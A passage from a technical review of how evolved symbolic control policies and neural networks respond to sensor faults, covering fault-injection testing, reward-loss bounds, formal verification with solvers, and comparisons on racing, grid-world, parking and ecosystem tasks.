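Memory can prolong the effect of a fault after the sensor recovers. On another track, the search found an accelerator program with the same structure but a weight of 5.02 on the running sum instead of 0.01. If a single reading goes missing while the engine is running at that program's target of 0.60, the bad reading adds 5.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.0 to the output until it drops out of the five-reading window. After clipping, the accelerator goes to full, then to zero when the reading returns, then to full again for three steps. A 20-millisecond fault therefore disturbs the accelerator for 100 milliseconds. In the first program, the running sum adds only about 0.004 after a similar fault.

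With a window, the error is at least certain to disappear. If a register keeps 90% of its value at each step, an error takes 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. A running sum of all past readings keeps the error indefinitely. For example, if a robot estimates distance travelled by adding up wheel-speed readings and a few go missing, its estimate stays too low until something resets it.

A program can also store which stage of a task it has reached. The parking program that Rajabpour and colleagues describe is a state machine, always in one of several modes, each with its own action. It stays in a mode until a condition for leaving that mode holds, so a front sensor stuck at a high value keeps the car in its forward mode.

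A brief low reading has the opposite effect, making the program switch to reverse too early. The program does not switch back when the reading recovers, because it is now checking the conditions for leaving reverse. If the car spent 100 steps at a distance of 0.50 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, only 2.3% of readings would fall below the program's threshold of 0.30, but the chance of reversing too early would be about 90%, since one wrong reading is enough. In a car park this might require only an extra manoeuvre. It would be more serious if the change of mode released a load or shut down an engine.

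One bad value can also feed several later tests. Suppose the small robot's sensor sits 10 centimetres behind its bumper and the program contains three safeguards:

```
gap = front - 0.1
if gap < 0.6: slow down
if gap < 0.4: turn
if gap < 0.2: stop
```

If `front` sticks at 2 metres, `gap` sticks at 1.9, and all three safeguards fail together. If each test had its own sensor and an independent 2.3% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong together only about once in 80,000 steps. The same concern applies to programs that condense many readings into a few values, because an error in one value can affect everything computed from it. Kelly and colleagues' policy for the four-legged robot, for example, condenses its readings into four states.

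### Errors that disappear inside a program

Most errors in a large evolved program never reach its output. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten expression trees to compute the Fibonacci sequence. Eight had more than 20,000 nodes. He replaced the value at a single node with a random integer and recalculated the output, repeating this almost ten million times in total. The output was unchanged in 99.7% of cases. Adding 1 to the value instead gave nearly the same result.

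The errors disappeared at functions that gave the same result with the wrong value as with the right one. Some small errors stopped at the same point in every test case. About a fifth of these stopped at a multiplication by zero, and the rest stopped at a function that looks up an earlier result, almost always because that function returned a default value with or without the error. Each extra level between the error and the output reduced the chance of an effect by 18% to 28%. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes this process as dilution. Each function mixes a leaf's influence with that of other leaves, and in a large tree the result can become completely independent of the leaf.

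Langdon concludes that highly evolved programs are robust. A comparison can hide an error because it passes on only which side of the threshold a reading is on. An error smaller than the distance between the correct reading and the threshold therefore has no effect.

But this robustness offers limited protection against a failed sensor. Langdon changed one node at a time, whereas a failed sensor changes every leaf that reads it. Readable policies are also much smaller than his trees, so most of their inputs are close to the output. In his smallest tree, which had 771 nodes, 7.5% of errors reached the output, and the racing program is far smaller.

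The result is also hard to apply to inputs that a policy relies on. If random numbers at a node never change the output, the correct value at that node didn't matter either. A useful input must be able to change the policy's action, so a wrong reading from it can change the action too.

### Sudden and gradual responses

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) explains when an `if` makes a program's output jump. A program is continuous if arbitrarily small changes in its inputs cause only arbitrarily small changes in its output. Conditional branches are the most basic reason programs are discontinuous, but not every branch causes a jump. For example, the absolute value of x is x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and the two formulas agree at zero. The paper's method proves that a conditional is continuous by checking that each branch is continuous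 and that the branches agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. The racing program fails this check by only 0.16.

Continuity alone does not make a program safe. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that eˣ is continuous but greatly amplifies errors. They also use a stricter property, Lipschitz continuity, under which an input error of size δ changes the output by at most Kδ for some constant K. Before clipping, the racing program is continuous in its latest `RPM` reading, but it multiplies an error in that reading by 3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79 ≈ 53.

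An evolved formula can have the same problem without any `if` statements. The command for one joint of the simulated hopping robot is sin(exp(s[8])). When s[8] is −3, an error of 0.1 in the reading changes the command by about 0.005. When s[8] is 3, the same error changes it from 0.94 to −0.20, which reverses its direction.

A smooth rule could instead set the small robot's turning rate to 1 − `front`, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. An offset of 0.1 would then change the turning rate by 0.1 at most distances below a metre. Under the original rule, the same offset has no effect when the wall is 80 centimetres away, but at 45 centimetres it makes the robot drive on when it should turn.

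A threshold rule is worse when the true value is often near the threshold and the two actions differ greatly, especially if the robot can't undo the wrong one. A smooth rule is worse when its slope is steep or when a small constant error matters, because any error changes its output. It also passes noise to the motors at every step, while a threshold rule does so only near the threshold. Large faults affect both rules in mostly the same way. If the sensor sticks at 2 metres, both send the robot straight ahead, and if the software replaces a missing reading with zero, both make it turn as sharply as they can.

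### When the threshold is wrong

A threshold works only if it marks the point at which the right action changes, and that point depends on the environment. Suppose the small robot drives at speed v and its tyres can slow it at a rate a. It needs v²/(2a) of distance to stop. At 1 metre per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this is 25 centimetres, so reacting 50 centimetres from the wall leaves plenty of room. If the waxed floor reduces the deceleration to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 62.5 centimetres. Its rule still reacts at 50, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second.

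The right threshold has moved by at least 12.5 centimetres. As with CartPole's tilted track, the effect resembles a sensor offset but needs a different remedy. Adding a second distance sensor or recalibrating the first would not help, because the first is already correct. The robot would have to measure its tyres' grip or use a threshold that also works on the slippery floor.

Constants in published programs can reflect the conditions of the search in the same way. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the accelerator program learned on Aalborg, the harder of two tracks, has targets of 0.40 and 0.44, while the one learned on CG-Speedway-1 has targets of 0.60 and 0.64. Neither accelerator program measures the bends ahead, so neither can adjust its target when the road changes. The learned policies still completed laps on unseen tracks of comparable difficulty, which suggests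 that the constants still work when the track changes somewhat.

The parking task tests a change in surroundings more directly. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state-machine policies with gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 between the parked cars, then tested them with gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. The sensors worked throughout, but the average success rate fell from 26% to 16%. The experiment does not separate the effect of fixed thresholds from the greater difficulty of parking in a tighter space. Two of the 30 policies succeeded from all 100 starting positions with both sets of gaps, so a fixed rule can still work in a changed environment if its thresholds leave enough room.

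## How to test a policy for dependence on its sensors

A sensor test runs the same policy with and without a fault and compares the scores. Trying every combination of faults is rarely possible. If each of the 29 racing sensors can be working or dead, there are more than 500 million combinations. A practical procedure is to read the code to find which sensors can affect the action, then disable those sensors singly, in pairs and at increasing rates.

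### Trace the inputs through the code

The trace starts at the action and works backwards. Suppose a robot runs this program at every step:

```
r1 = speed * 2
r2 = front - 0.1
r3 = r1 + spare
if r2 < 0.4: turn
else: go forward
```

The action depends on `r2`, which depends on `front`. `speed` and `spare` affect only `r3`, which no later line uses, so faults in them can't change the action. If the registers keep their contents between steps, the trace must also include values from earlier steps. For example, if the second line were `r2 = front - 0.1 * r3`, it would use the `r3` left over from the previous step, and all three sensors could affect the action.

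Tracing can show that a policy doesn't depend on an input, but it can't show that an input matters. The two branches of an `if` may lead to almost the same action, as they do in the racing program's test of `TrackPos`. Another input may supply the same information, or the rule that contains the traced input may never fire.

In *Can Explainability Metrics Improve Genetic Programming?*, Paul, Plump and colleagues (2026) studied evolved policies for 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid. Each policy is an ordered list of rules, which pair conditions with moves. Many lists had rules whose conditions never held during play, and the researchers removed these before comparing policies.

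Before a sensor test, it would be a mistake to remove rules that never fire in normal operation, because a sensor failure can trigger them. For example, a rule that stops the robot if `front` exceeds 5 metres never fires in a room 4 metres wide, but it fires at once if the software replaces a missing reading with the sensor's maximum range of 10 metres.

### Disable each input in turn

Let J₀ be the average score with all sensors working and Jᵢ the average score with input i disabled. The loss J₀ − Jᵢ measures how much the policy relies on that input. Both sets of runs should use the same starting positions and random numbers, so that the difference is not due to luck.

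The result depends on what replaces the reading, as it did for the small robot. A thorough test therefore uses zero, the last correct reading and both ends of the sensor's range as replacements, and gives the worst result as well as the average. The fault should also begin partway through some runs. The racing program's accelerator, for example, jumps when `RPM` suddenly disappears, and a test with `RPM` missing from the start would not show this.

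Rare but large losses can have little effect on a policy's average score. If a dead sensor lowers the score by 100 points in 2% of episodes and has no effect in the others, the average falls by only two points. A test of 50 episodes has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of these large losses.

### Disable pairs

Testing one sensor at a time can miss a policy's dependence on a pair of sensors. The small robot's backup rule still works if only one of `front` and `spare` sticks at 2 metres, so each sensor looks unnecessary. If both stick there, the robot never turns.

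The test compares the performance lost when both inputs are disabled with the sum of the losses when each is disabled alone. If the joint loss is much larger, the policy could use either input to compensate for losing the other. The joint loss can also be smaller than the sum. For example, a program that calculates speed from two position readings fails when either is missing, so disabling the second does little more damage.

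Twenty-nine sensors form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three. Tracing reduces the number of combinations to test. A program that reads six inputs has only 15 pairs, and the racing accelerator has one. If there are still too many, it makes sense to begin with sensors that share a cable or power supply, because they are likely to fail together.

### Raise the fault rate

The next test makes sensors fail and recover during the run, and plots the score as faults become more common. In the simplest suitable model, at every step, each working sensor fails with probability a and each failed sensor recovers with probability b.

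Let d be the long-run share of time that the sensor is down. Over a long run, failures and recoveries must balance, so

(1 − d)a = db, which gives d = a/(a + b).

An outage lasts exactly k steps if the sensor stays down k − 1 times and then recovers, which has probability (1 − b)ᵏ⁻¹b. The average length is 1/b.

Many tests instead drop each reading independently. A drop probability of 10%, for example, is the special case a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The table compares this case with a sensor that fails less often but takes longer to recover.

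| | Independent dropout (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) | Persistent faults (a = 0.01, b = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time down | 10% | 10% |
| Average outage | 1.1 steps | 11.1 steps |
| Outages per 1,000 steps | about 90 | about 9 |
| Chance that an outage lasts at least 10 steps | one in a billion | 43% |

Both sensors lose about 100 readings in 1,000 steps, but a policy that copes with the first may crash with the second. A useful test therefore varies the share of time a sensor is down, d, separately from the length of its outages. To change d without changing the average outage length, the tester keeps b fixed and sets a = bd/(1 − d). For example, raising d to 30% while keeping the 11-step outages requires a ≈ 0.039.

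### Try faults that evolution did not include

A policy that evolved with noisy sensors may average its readings, which does not correct an offset. The last round of tests should therefore use fault types that were absent during evolution. For this policy, they would include offsets, stuck values and dropout.

Changes to the task should be tested separately, because they can make a policy fail even when its sensors work perfectly. Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved readable policies for Atari video games. The policies performed about as well as black-box methods in ordinary play but did worse with random frame-skipping, in which the game repeats an action for a varying number of frames. The images were still correct, so this result doesn't show how the policies would perform with a broken camera.

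### A study of sensor outages in neural networks

*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-state model to sensors that fail together. Each sensor has its own two-state process, and so does each group of sensors, such as sensors that share a power line. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working, so the fraction of time a sensor is available is the fraction of time the sensor itself works multiplied by the fraction of time its group works.

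The researchers tested neural networks, not evolved programs, on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They divided each robot's readings into three groups. Individual sensors failed with probability 1% per step and groups with probability 55%, and both recovered with probability 90%. The availability of a reading was therefore

0.90/(0.01 + 0.90) × 0.90/(0.55 + 0.90) ≈ 0.61.

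About 39% of readings were missing at any time, and often a whole group was missing at once. The software replaced each missing value with zero and gave the policy a separate signal showing which readings were missing.

The researchers trained all the networks for a million steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They repeated the training with eight random seeds and evaluated the policies over 100 episodes. The simplest network was feed-forward and received only the current readings. Others carried a summary of the past from step to step. A Transformer kept a list of recent observations and learned which to use.

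With all sensors working, the feed-forward network often scored highest, though the Transformer did best on HalfCheetah. Every network did worse with sensor faults, and the feed-forward network had the largest average drop, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. Networks that carried a summary occasionally scored slightly higher than the feed-forward network, but more often they had more episodes with very low scores. The Transformer had the highest median score on all four robots.

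UniTS, another Transformer design, did poorly throughout. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suspect this is because it processes the sensors' histories separately before combining them. A robot's joints move together, so one joint's readings can help fill in another's.

The outages in this experiment lasted only about 1.1 steps on average with the published settings, although the paper presents its faults as persistent. The groups recovered so quickly that independent dropout at the same rate would have produced longer outages, about 1.6 steps. For 88% of missing readings, the correct value from the previous step was available. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, this would be true of only 9%. The Transformer's success is therefore good evidence that a list of recent readings helps with brief gaps whose locations are known. It is weaker evidence about long outages, and it does not cover undetected stuck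 sensors.

### A bound on the lost reward

The same paper proves a limit on how much reward missing readings can cost. For a policy that chooses its action from the current readings, the average loss is at most

L_Q L_π / (1 − γ) × Σᵢ dᵢhᵢ,

where dᵢ is the share of time that sensor i is down and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

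The formula tracks how a missing reading affects the action and then the expected future reward. Replacing the reading with zero changes it by hᵢ on average. The action then changes by at most L_π times that amount, and the expected future reward by at most L_Q times the change in the action. The reading is missing for a fraction dᵢ of the time, and summing the discount factors over all steps gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

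The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Every reading has a maximum size.
- A small change in the readings causes only a proportionally small change in the policy's actions, so L_π is finite.
- A small change in the action causes only a proportionally small change in expected future reward, so L_Q is finite.
- The robot and its sensors together settle into a stable long-run pattern at a steady rate, whatever state they start in.
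- Faults occur independently of what the robot is doing.

The last assumption fails if low sun blinds a camera whenever the robot faces west, or if a collision loosens a wire.

The average loss in the formula depends on the time down but not on the length of outages. Length enters through a second term, which limits how far the loss in a single run can exceed the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is no more than

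C × min{√(2τ ln(2/δ)/(1 − γ²)) + (4/3)τ ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ)}.

Here C is the largest possible loss from one step, and τ is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the system's current state. For a single sensor, the paper's estimate of τ is ln 4/(a + b), which is about 1.4 steps for the independent dropout in the table and 14 for the persistent faults.

With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and a confidence of 95%, the excess is at most about 30C for independent dropout. For persistent faults, the first expression is 140C, so the cap of 100C applies, which is also the most the policy could lose if every sensor were dead at every step. The bound on a single run therefore gives no useful guarantee for persistent faults, although the bound on the average still holds.

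### Policies with hard thresholds

The bound does not cover the small robot's original rule. The robot drives forward at 0.501 metres and turns at 0.499. The action changes by the same amount however close together the readings on either side of this switch are, so no finite L_π can satisfy the second assumption. The racing accelerator also fails this assumption, because its output jumps by 0.16 at the edge of the central band. In addition, it uses past readings, which the theorem does not allow for.

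Some symbolic policies qualify, such as the hopping robot's formula sin(exp(s[8])), which has no jumps and has a limited slope as long as s[8] is limited. A threshold can also qualify if the policy adds random noise to the reading before the test, because the probability of each action changes gradually, as in the wrong-branch formula. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a change of 1 centimetre in the reading changes the probability of turning by at most four percentage points. However, the noise sometimes makes the robot choose wrongly near the threshold even when its sensor works.

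A cruder bound does not require smoothness. Let G be the largest difference in expected future reward between any two actions in the same situation, and let q be the share of time that at least one sensor the policy uses is down. The policy loses at most G at each affected step, so the average loss is at most Gq/(1 − γ). For a policy that reads two independent sensors, each down 10% of the time, q is 19%. The bound is useful when no single mistake loses much reward, but it is nearly useless when one wrong action can wreck the robot, because G is then very large.

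### Proving what a program can do

Formal verification uses logic to check a property for every input in a specified range, not only the inputs that occur during a test. It suits short symbolic programs because their branches and formulas translate directly into logical conditions.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* proves a smoothness property for the racing accelerator, in addition to limits on its output for normal readings. If the `RPM` reading changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six steps, the output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A rough calculation shows why. The program multiplies a sudden change in `RPM` by about 53, so a change of 0.006 moves the output by about 0.32. A switch between the program's two branches adds 0.16, for a total of 0.48.

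When the `RPM` sensor fails, the reading can drop from 0.44 to zero in one step, more than 70 times the change the property allows. The proof is still correct, but its bound on the output no longer applies, and in the earlier example the output jumps by 23.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved properties of whole tasks. Their policies were decision trees trained to imitate neural networks rather than evolved. Their method, VIPER, runs the current tree, records the action the network would have chosen in each situation, and trains a new tree on these records. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.

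One tree controlled the paddle in a simplified version of Pong. The ball bounces off the walls and the top of the screen, and the game ends if it misses the paddle at the bottom. The neural network that the tree imitated averaged a perfect score over 50 test runs. The tree had only 31 nodes and also played perfectly in testing.

To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers had to show that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, so the game goes on forever. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's decisions as logical conditions, then used a solver called Z3 to search for a starting position from which the ball does not return. If no such position exists, the tree never loses.

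Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the case and found that the tree chose a clearly bad action in one region. They added a condition at the top of the tree to select a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

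Test runs can easily miss an error that appears from only a few starting positions. The original neural network did not fail in the case that Z3 found, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in other cases.

They also measured how large a sensor error a tree can tolerate in a given situation. A policy is ε-robust in that situation if its action stays the same whenever every reading is within ε of its correct value. For the small robot, the largest such ε is the distance to the threshold. For a 769-node tree that played Atari Pong perfectly, it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in five randomly chosen situations, and each calculation took less than three seconds. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

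A policy that is easy to verify can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deep trees for this, because a person can't work through their decisions unaided.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof applies to a model of the task, which may be simpler than the task. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps in a version of CartPole where the cart moves to the right, although a full episode earned 200 points. Their proof used a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

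The choice of property to test also matters. In another version, the neural network and the tree both earned perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of always settling at the target position. The reward required only that the pole stay up. To prove stability, the researchers had to train a new tree on a different controller, and their proof covered only starting states within 0.03 of the target in each variable.

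The Pong and CartPole proofs also assume that the policy receives correct readings. ε-robustness allows for small errors, but shows only that the action stays the same in one situation. A missing reading replaced by zero may be much further than ε from the correct value. If the action changes, ε does not indicate whether the change is harmless or fatal.

A proof can cover larger faults if the model includes them. Suppose the small robot drives at 1 metre per second, takes ten readings per second, needs 25 centimetres to avoid a wall, and treats a missing reading as open space. It moves 10 centimetres between readings, so its first reading below 0.5 comes when the wall is at least 40 centimetres away. If k readings in a row go missing from that point, the robot reacts at least 40 − 10k centimetres from the wall. One missing reading leaves at least 30 centimetres, so the robot always avoids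 the wall, but two may leave only 20, which is too little. In the two-state model, 10% of outages last at least two steps when b = 0.9, and 91% do when b = 0.09.

### Does reading the code predict failures?

Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining neural networks, produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. In *Quand les algorithmes évoluent pour explorer le vivant*, a French talk mostly about medical images, Cussat-Blanc argues that such tools show which parts of an image a network relies on but not why, and that they can mislead or miss key parts of the network's reasoning.

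*Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* (2025) compares common explanation tools with reading a policy directly. The researchers used genetic programming to evolve policies for three Atari games, each a graph of limited size built from simple image-processing operations. Following the graph explained a policy's decisions more completely than the tools did. Nadizar (2025), in *Interpretable Control Policies*, describes the advantage of direct reading as revealing what the controller "really does".

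The policies in this line of work play competently. In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* (Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues, 2026), they averaged 19.5 points in Pong, 26.1 in Freeway and 172 in Bowling, compared with human averages of 14.6, 29.6 and 161.

The Atari comparison supports the claim that a policy's decisions can be fully explained, but it does not establish that a reader could correctly predict how the policy fails when part of the screen goes dark. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to rank a policy's inputs by importance from the code alone, then compare that ranking with the measured loss in performance from disabling each input.

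The 2048 policies suggest that results may be mixed. Paul and colleagues found that measures of how similar two programs look did not predict how similarly they perform, partly because changing a single condition can have a dramatic effect. Two measures that required running the policies worked much better: how evenly a policy spread its moves over the four directions, and how often the conditions behind a move referred to that same direction. Together they accounted for more than 80% of the variation. None of these measures involved faults, so the result concerns ordinary performance.

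The researchers in the racing study used the code to choose which two sensors to block, but they had to run the car to find out how far it would get. In simplified Pong, the tree was small enough to read, but the researchers needed a solver to find the error. Once they knew which starting position led to the miss, they could read the tree to find the faulty decision and correct it.

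## Whether symbolic policies are more fragile than neural networks

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with two of the 29 sensors blocked, the racing program drove much further than the neural network that had guided its search, even though those two are the only sensors the program reads. This test is the most direct evidence that a symbolic policy can cope with failing sensors better than a network can.

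### Racing with blocked sensors

During each race, the `RPM` and `TrackPos` sensors had a fixed probability of returning a null instead of the correct reading. The researchers measured how far the car drove before it crashed.

| Track | Measure | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, sensors working | 1:01.56 | 0:54.27 |
| | Distance, 50% blocked | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| | Distance, 90% blocked | 200 m | 17 m |
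| Aalborg | Lap time, sensors working | 2:38.87 | 1:49.66 |
| | Distance, 50% blocked | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| | Distance, 90% blocked | 287 m | 20 m |

At 50% blocking, the program went 94 times as far as the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 21 times as far on Aalborg. The choice of which sensors to block should have favoured the network, which still had 27 working sensors, while the program had no others to use.

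The program was still fragile. Raising the blocking rate from 50% to 90% cut its distance by 90% on CG-Speedway-1 and by 81% on Aalborg. If the simulator blocks a sensor independently at each step, the average outage lasts two steps (0.04 seconds) at the 50% rate and ten steps (0.2 seconds) at the 90% rate.

The steering formula may explain why the program copes with short outages. If the software reads the null as zero, the steering jolts one way when `TrackPos` disappears and equally sharply the other way when the reading returns. The two jolts largely cancel in a short outage, but in a long one the car has time to drift towards the edge of the track before the second jolt.

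The network's early crashes are harder to explain, and the paper does not identify their cause. The network steered violently even when every sensor worked, which may have contributed. Steering commands range from −1 to 1, so a policy that spent half its time at each extreme would have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the network's steering was 0.60 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.90 on Aalborg, compared with 0.13 and 0.25 for the program. A smoother network might have survived for longer.

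The program was smoother than the network but slower, taking 13% longer per lap on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg. But it did better on new tracks. The researchers tried each policy on two tracks it had not trained on, of similar difficulty to its training track. The programs completed laps on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all four after between 1,608 and 3,232 metres.

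### A cautious network on new tracks

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program coped with new tracks because it drove slowly, and not because it was a program. A policy that learns to go flat out on an easy track will probably crash on a track with sharper bends. They tested this by retraining the network with a reward that made speed less attractive. At each step, the reward is

V(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|),

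where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original network learned with β = 1 and the cautious one with β = 0.5.

Suppose the car points straight along the track, so θ = 0 and the reward is V(β − |d|). If d is 1 at the edge of the track, as it is for `TrackPos`, then with β = 1 driving faster raises the reward everywhere on the track. With β = 0.5, it raises the reward only in the middle half of the track and lowers it further out. On the centre line, driving faster raises the reward up to an angle of 45 degrees with β = 1, but only up to about 27 degrees with β = 0.5.

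The cautious reward made training unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap of CG-Speedway-1, and only four of 15 learned to complete a lap of Aalborg. Those that learned often succeeded on new tracks. Of the 13 trained on CG-Speedway-1, 76% completed CG Track 2 and 69% completed E-Road. All four trained on Aalborg completed both of their new tracks, Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen.

These results show that neural networks can transfer to new tracks, but speed does not fully explain which policies do. On Aalborg, the cautious networks lapped in 2:24, faster than the program's 2:38, and still coped with the new tracks. On CG-Speedway-1, they lapped in 1:17, slower than the program's 1:01, yet some of them failed on the new tracks while the program succeeded. The program's results come from only three training runs, so they don't prove that it is more reliable. If each run had a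 76% chance of success, all three would succeed 44% of the time.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs, if the search could find them, would also fail on new tracks. On this view, the existing programs hold up because they are less well optimised.

All of these tests changed the track and left the sensors working. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the sensor-blocking test, and nobody else seems to have run it with a cautious network. Caution might not help much there. At 90% blocking, the original network crashed within 20 metres, and a car that accelerates from a standstill at 5 metres per second squared is going only about 50 kilometres per hour by that point. But the cautious reward also increases the penalty for pointing away from the track's direction, which might lead to smoother steering.

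### Grid worlds, parking and a wide maze

The same reanalysis covers Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had found that programs kept working when the grid grew from at most 12 by 12 cells to 100 by 100, while neural networks mostly failed. The programs came from LEAPS, a system that searches a learned space of programs. They could sense only the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the way ahead was clear, whereas one of the networks received the entire grid.

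Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same local readings as the programs, plus its own last action. It needs the last action because different situations can produce the same readings. For example, a robot going up a staircase can receive the same readings as one going down.

| Average score on the 100 by 100 grid | Stairs | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
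| LEAPS programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network with the entire grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with local readings and a learned memory | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Small network with local readings and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the programs on every task. In the maze, local readings allow a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size and is much harder to learn from a picture of the whole grid. The network also had to be easy to train, since the one with a learned memory had the same local readings and often failed even on small grids. Changing a neural network's inputs and design could move the score from 0 to 1, as large a gap as any between programs and networks.

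Whether the programs or the networks were more fragile at parking depends on how fragility is defined. In the tighter gaps, the programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The programs lost far less, but the networks still parked slightly more often. The two programs that succeeded from all 100 starting positions in the training gaps also did so in the tighter ones, whereas none of the six networks (out of 15) with perfect training scores stayed perfect.

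The reanalysis also includes a task designed to favour programs. In an ordinary Karel maze the robot can follow a wall, but Rajabpour and colleagues built one with wider corridors, where the robot must remember which cells it has visited to find a short route. They used FunSearch, an evolutionary method in which a language model writes and revises the programs. After 21 iterations it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze at 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells. A network with a learned memory averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

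FunSearch evolves its programs, so this is the only part of the reanalysis that involves an evolved symbolic policy. It consists of a single run with ten starting positions. The program also reads the positions of the goal and every wall from the simulator, although the paper introduces the task as one in which the agent senses only neighbouring cells. The program's breadth-first search works for a maze of any size if the map is right, but it could plan a route through a wall that the map omitted.

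*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the work by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, sets out two requirements for a kind of policy to succeed outside its training conditions. Some policy of that kind must be able to do so, and the search must be able to find it. The paper concludes that suitable programs and networks both existed for the older benchmarks, and that the original networks failed because their training did not find a suitable policy.

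The second condition applies to symbolic policies too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree that learned to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding lava. The tree failed when the goal and the lava moved to random positions. A tree trained with the same method on random positions solved the task.

### Neural robots with symbolic actions

*Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2003) tests only neural networks, with weights evolved to control a small simulated robot. The paper calls a controller "symbolic" if its outputs are named actions, such as forward, left and right, each with a setting for speed or angle. A "classical" controller sets the speeds of the two motors directly. Symbolic controllers seem to lose about 10% of their performance in a new environment, while classical ones lose more than 20%, but those two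 figures come from different kinds of controller.

Some robots also had a supervisor, a network that chose at each step among four separately evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping, and sweeping the area. The supervisor could direct either symbolic or classical behaviours, so there were four designs.

The robot had to drive as much as possible without running out of energy. Its battery lasted 285 steps, and a full recharge took 100 steps in an area marked by a light. After evolution, Godzik and colleagues put the best robots in an arena three times larger.

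| Design | Loss of fitness in the larger arena |
|---|---|
| Classical controller | a few percent |
| Symbolic controller | about 10% |
| Supervisor with symbolic behaviours | about 12.5% |
| Supervisor with classical behaviours | more than 20% |

Without a supervisor, the classical design was more robust than the symbolic design, but with a supervisor the symbolic design was more robust. The robots' behavior partly explains this ranking. Robots without a supervisor mostly stayed near the recharge area, so the size of the arena barely affected them, while robots with a supervisor explored and failed to turn back in time.

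The ranking changed when recharging took twice as long. Supervisors with symbolic behaviours then did best because they stopped in the recharge area until the battery was full. Symbolic controllers without a supervisor survived past the first battery charge in about half of the trials, while classical ones never did. All four designs failed when an obstacle stood between the robot and the recharge area, since none had encountered obstacles in this task during evolution.

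Symbolic actions also made it easier for evolution to exploit a flaw in the simulator. In an earlier obstacle-avoidance task, half of the symbolic runs produced controllers that scored highly by switching the robot rapidly between full speed forward and full speed backward. This worked only because the simulated robot had no inertia. Classical controllers evolved this behavior only when they had more than 20 hidden neurons and a wider range of weights. Godzik and colleagues changed the score to reward only forward movement.

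### A contest of survival

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) compares the two kinds of policy in a simulated ecosystem. Agents on a 100-by-100 grid eat plants, hide in trees and avoid carnivores. They learn during their lives and reproduce when they have enough energy. The researchers ran 4,000 trials with each kind of policy and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

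Populations with programmatic policies lasted 1,277 steps on average, compared with 1,075 for neural ones, a difference of about 202 steps (95% confidence interval 180 to 223). With evolution but no learning, the averages were 1,013 for programmatic policies and 837 for neural ones. Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the neural populations that evolved without learning.

The programs in this study are unlike the short rules of earlier examples. Each consists of two "soft" rules that can apply partially. The strength of a rule is

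g = σ(w · x − τ),

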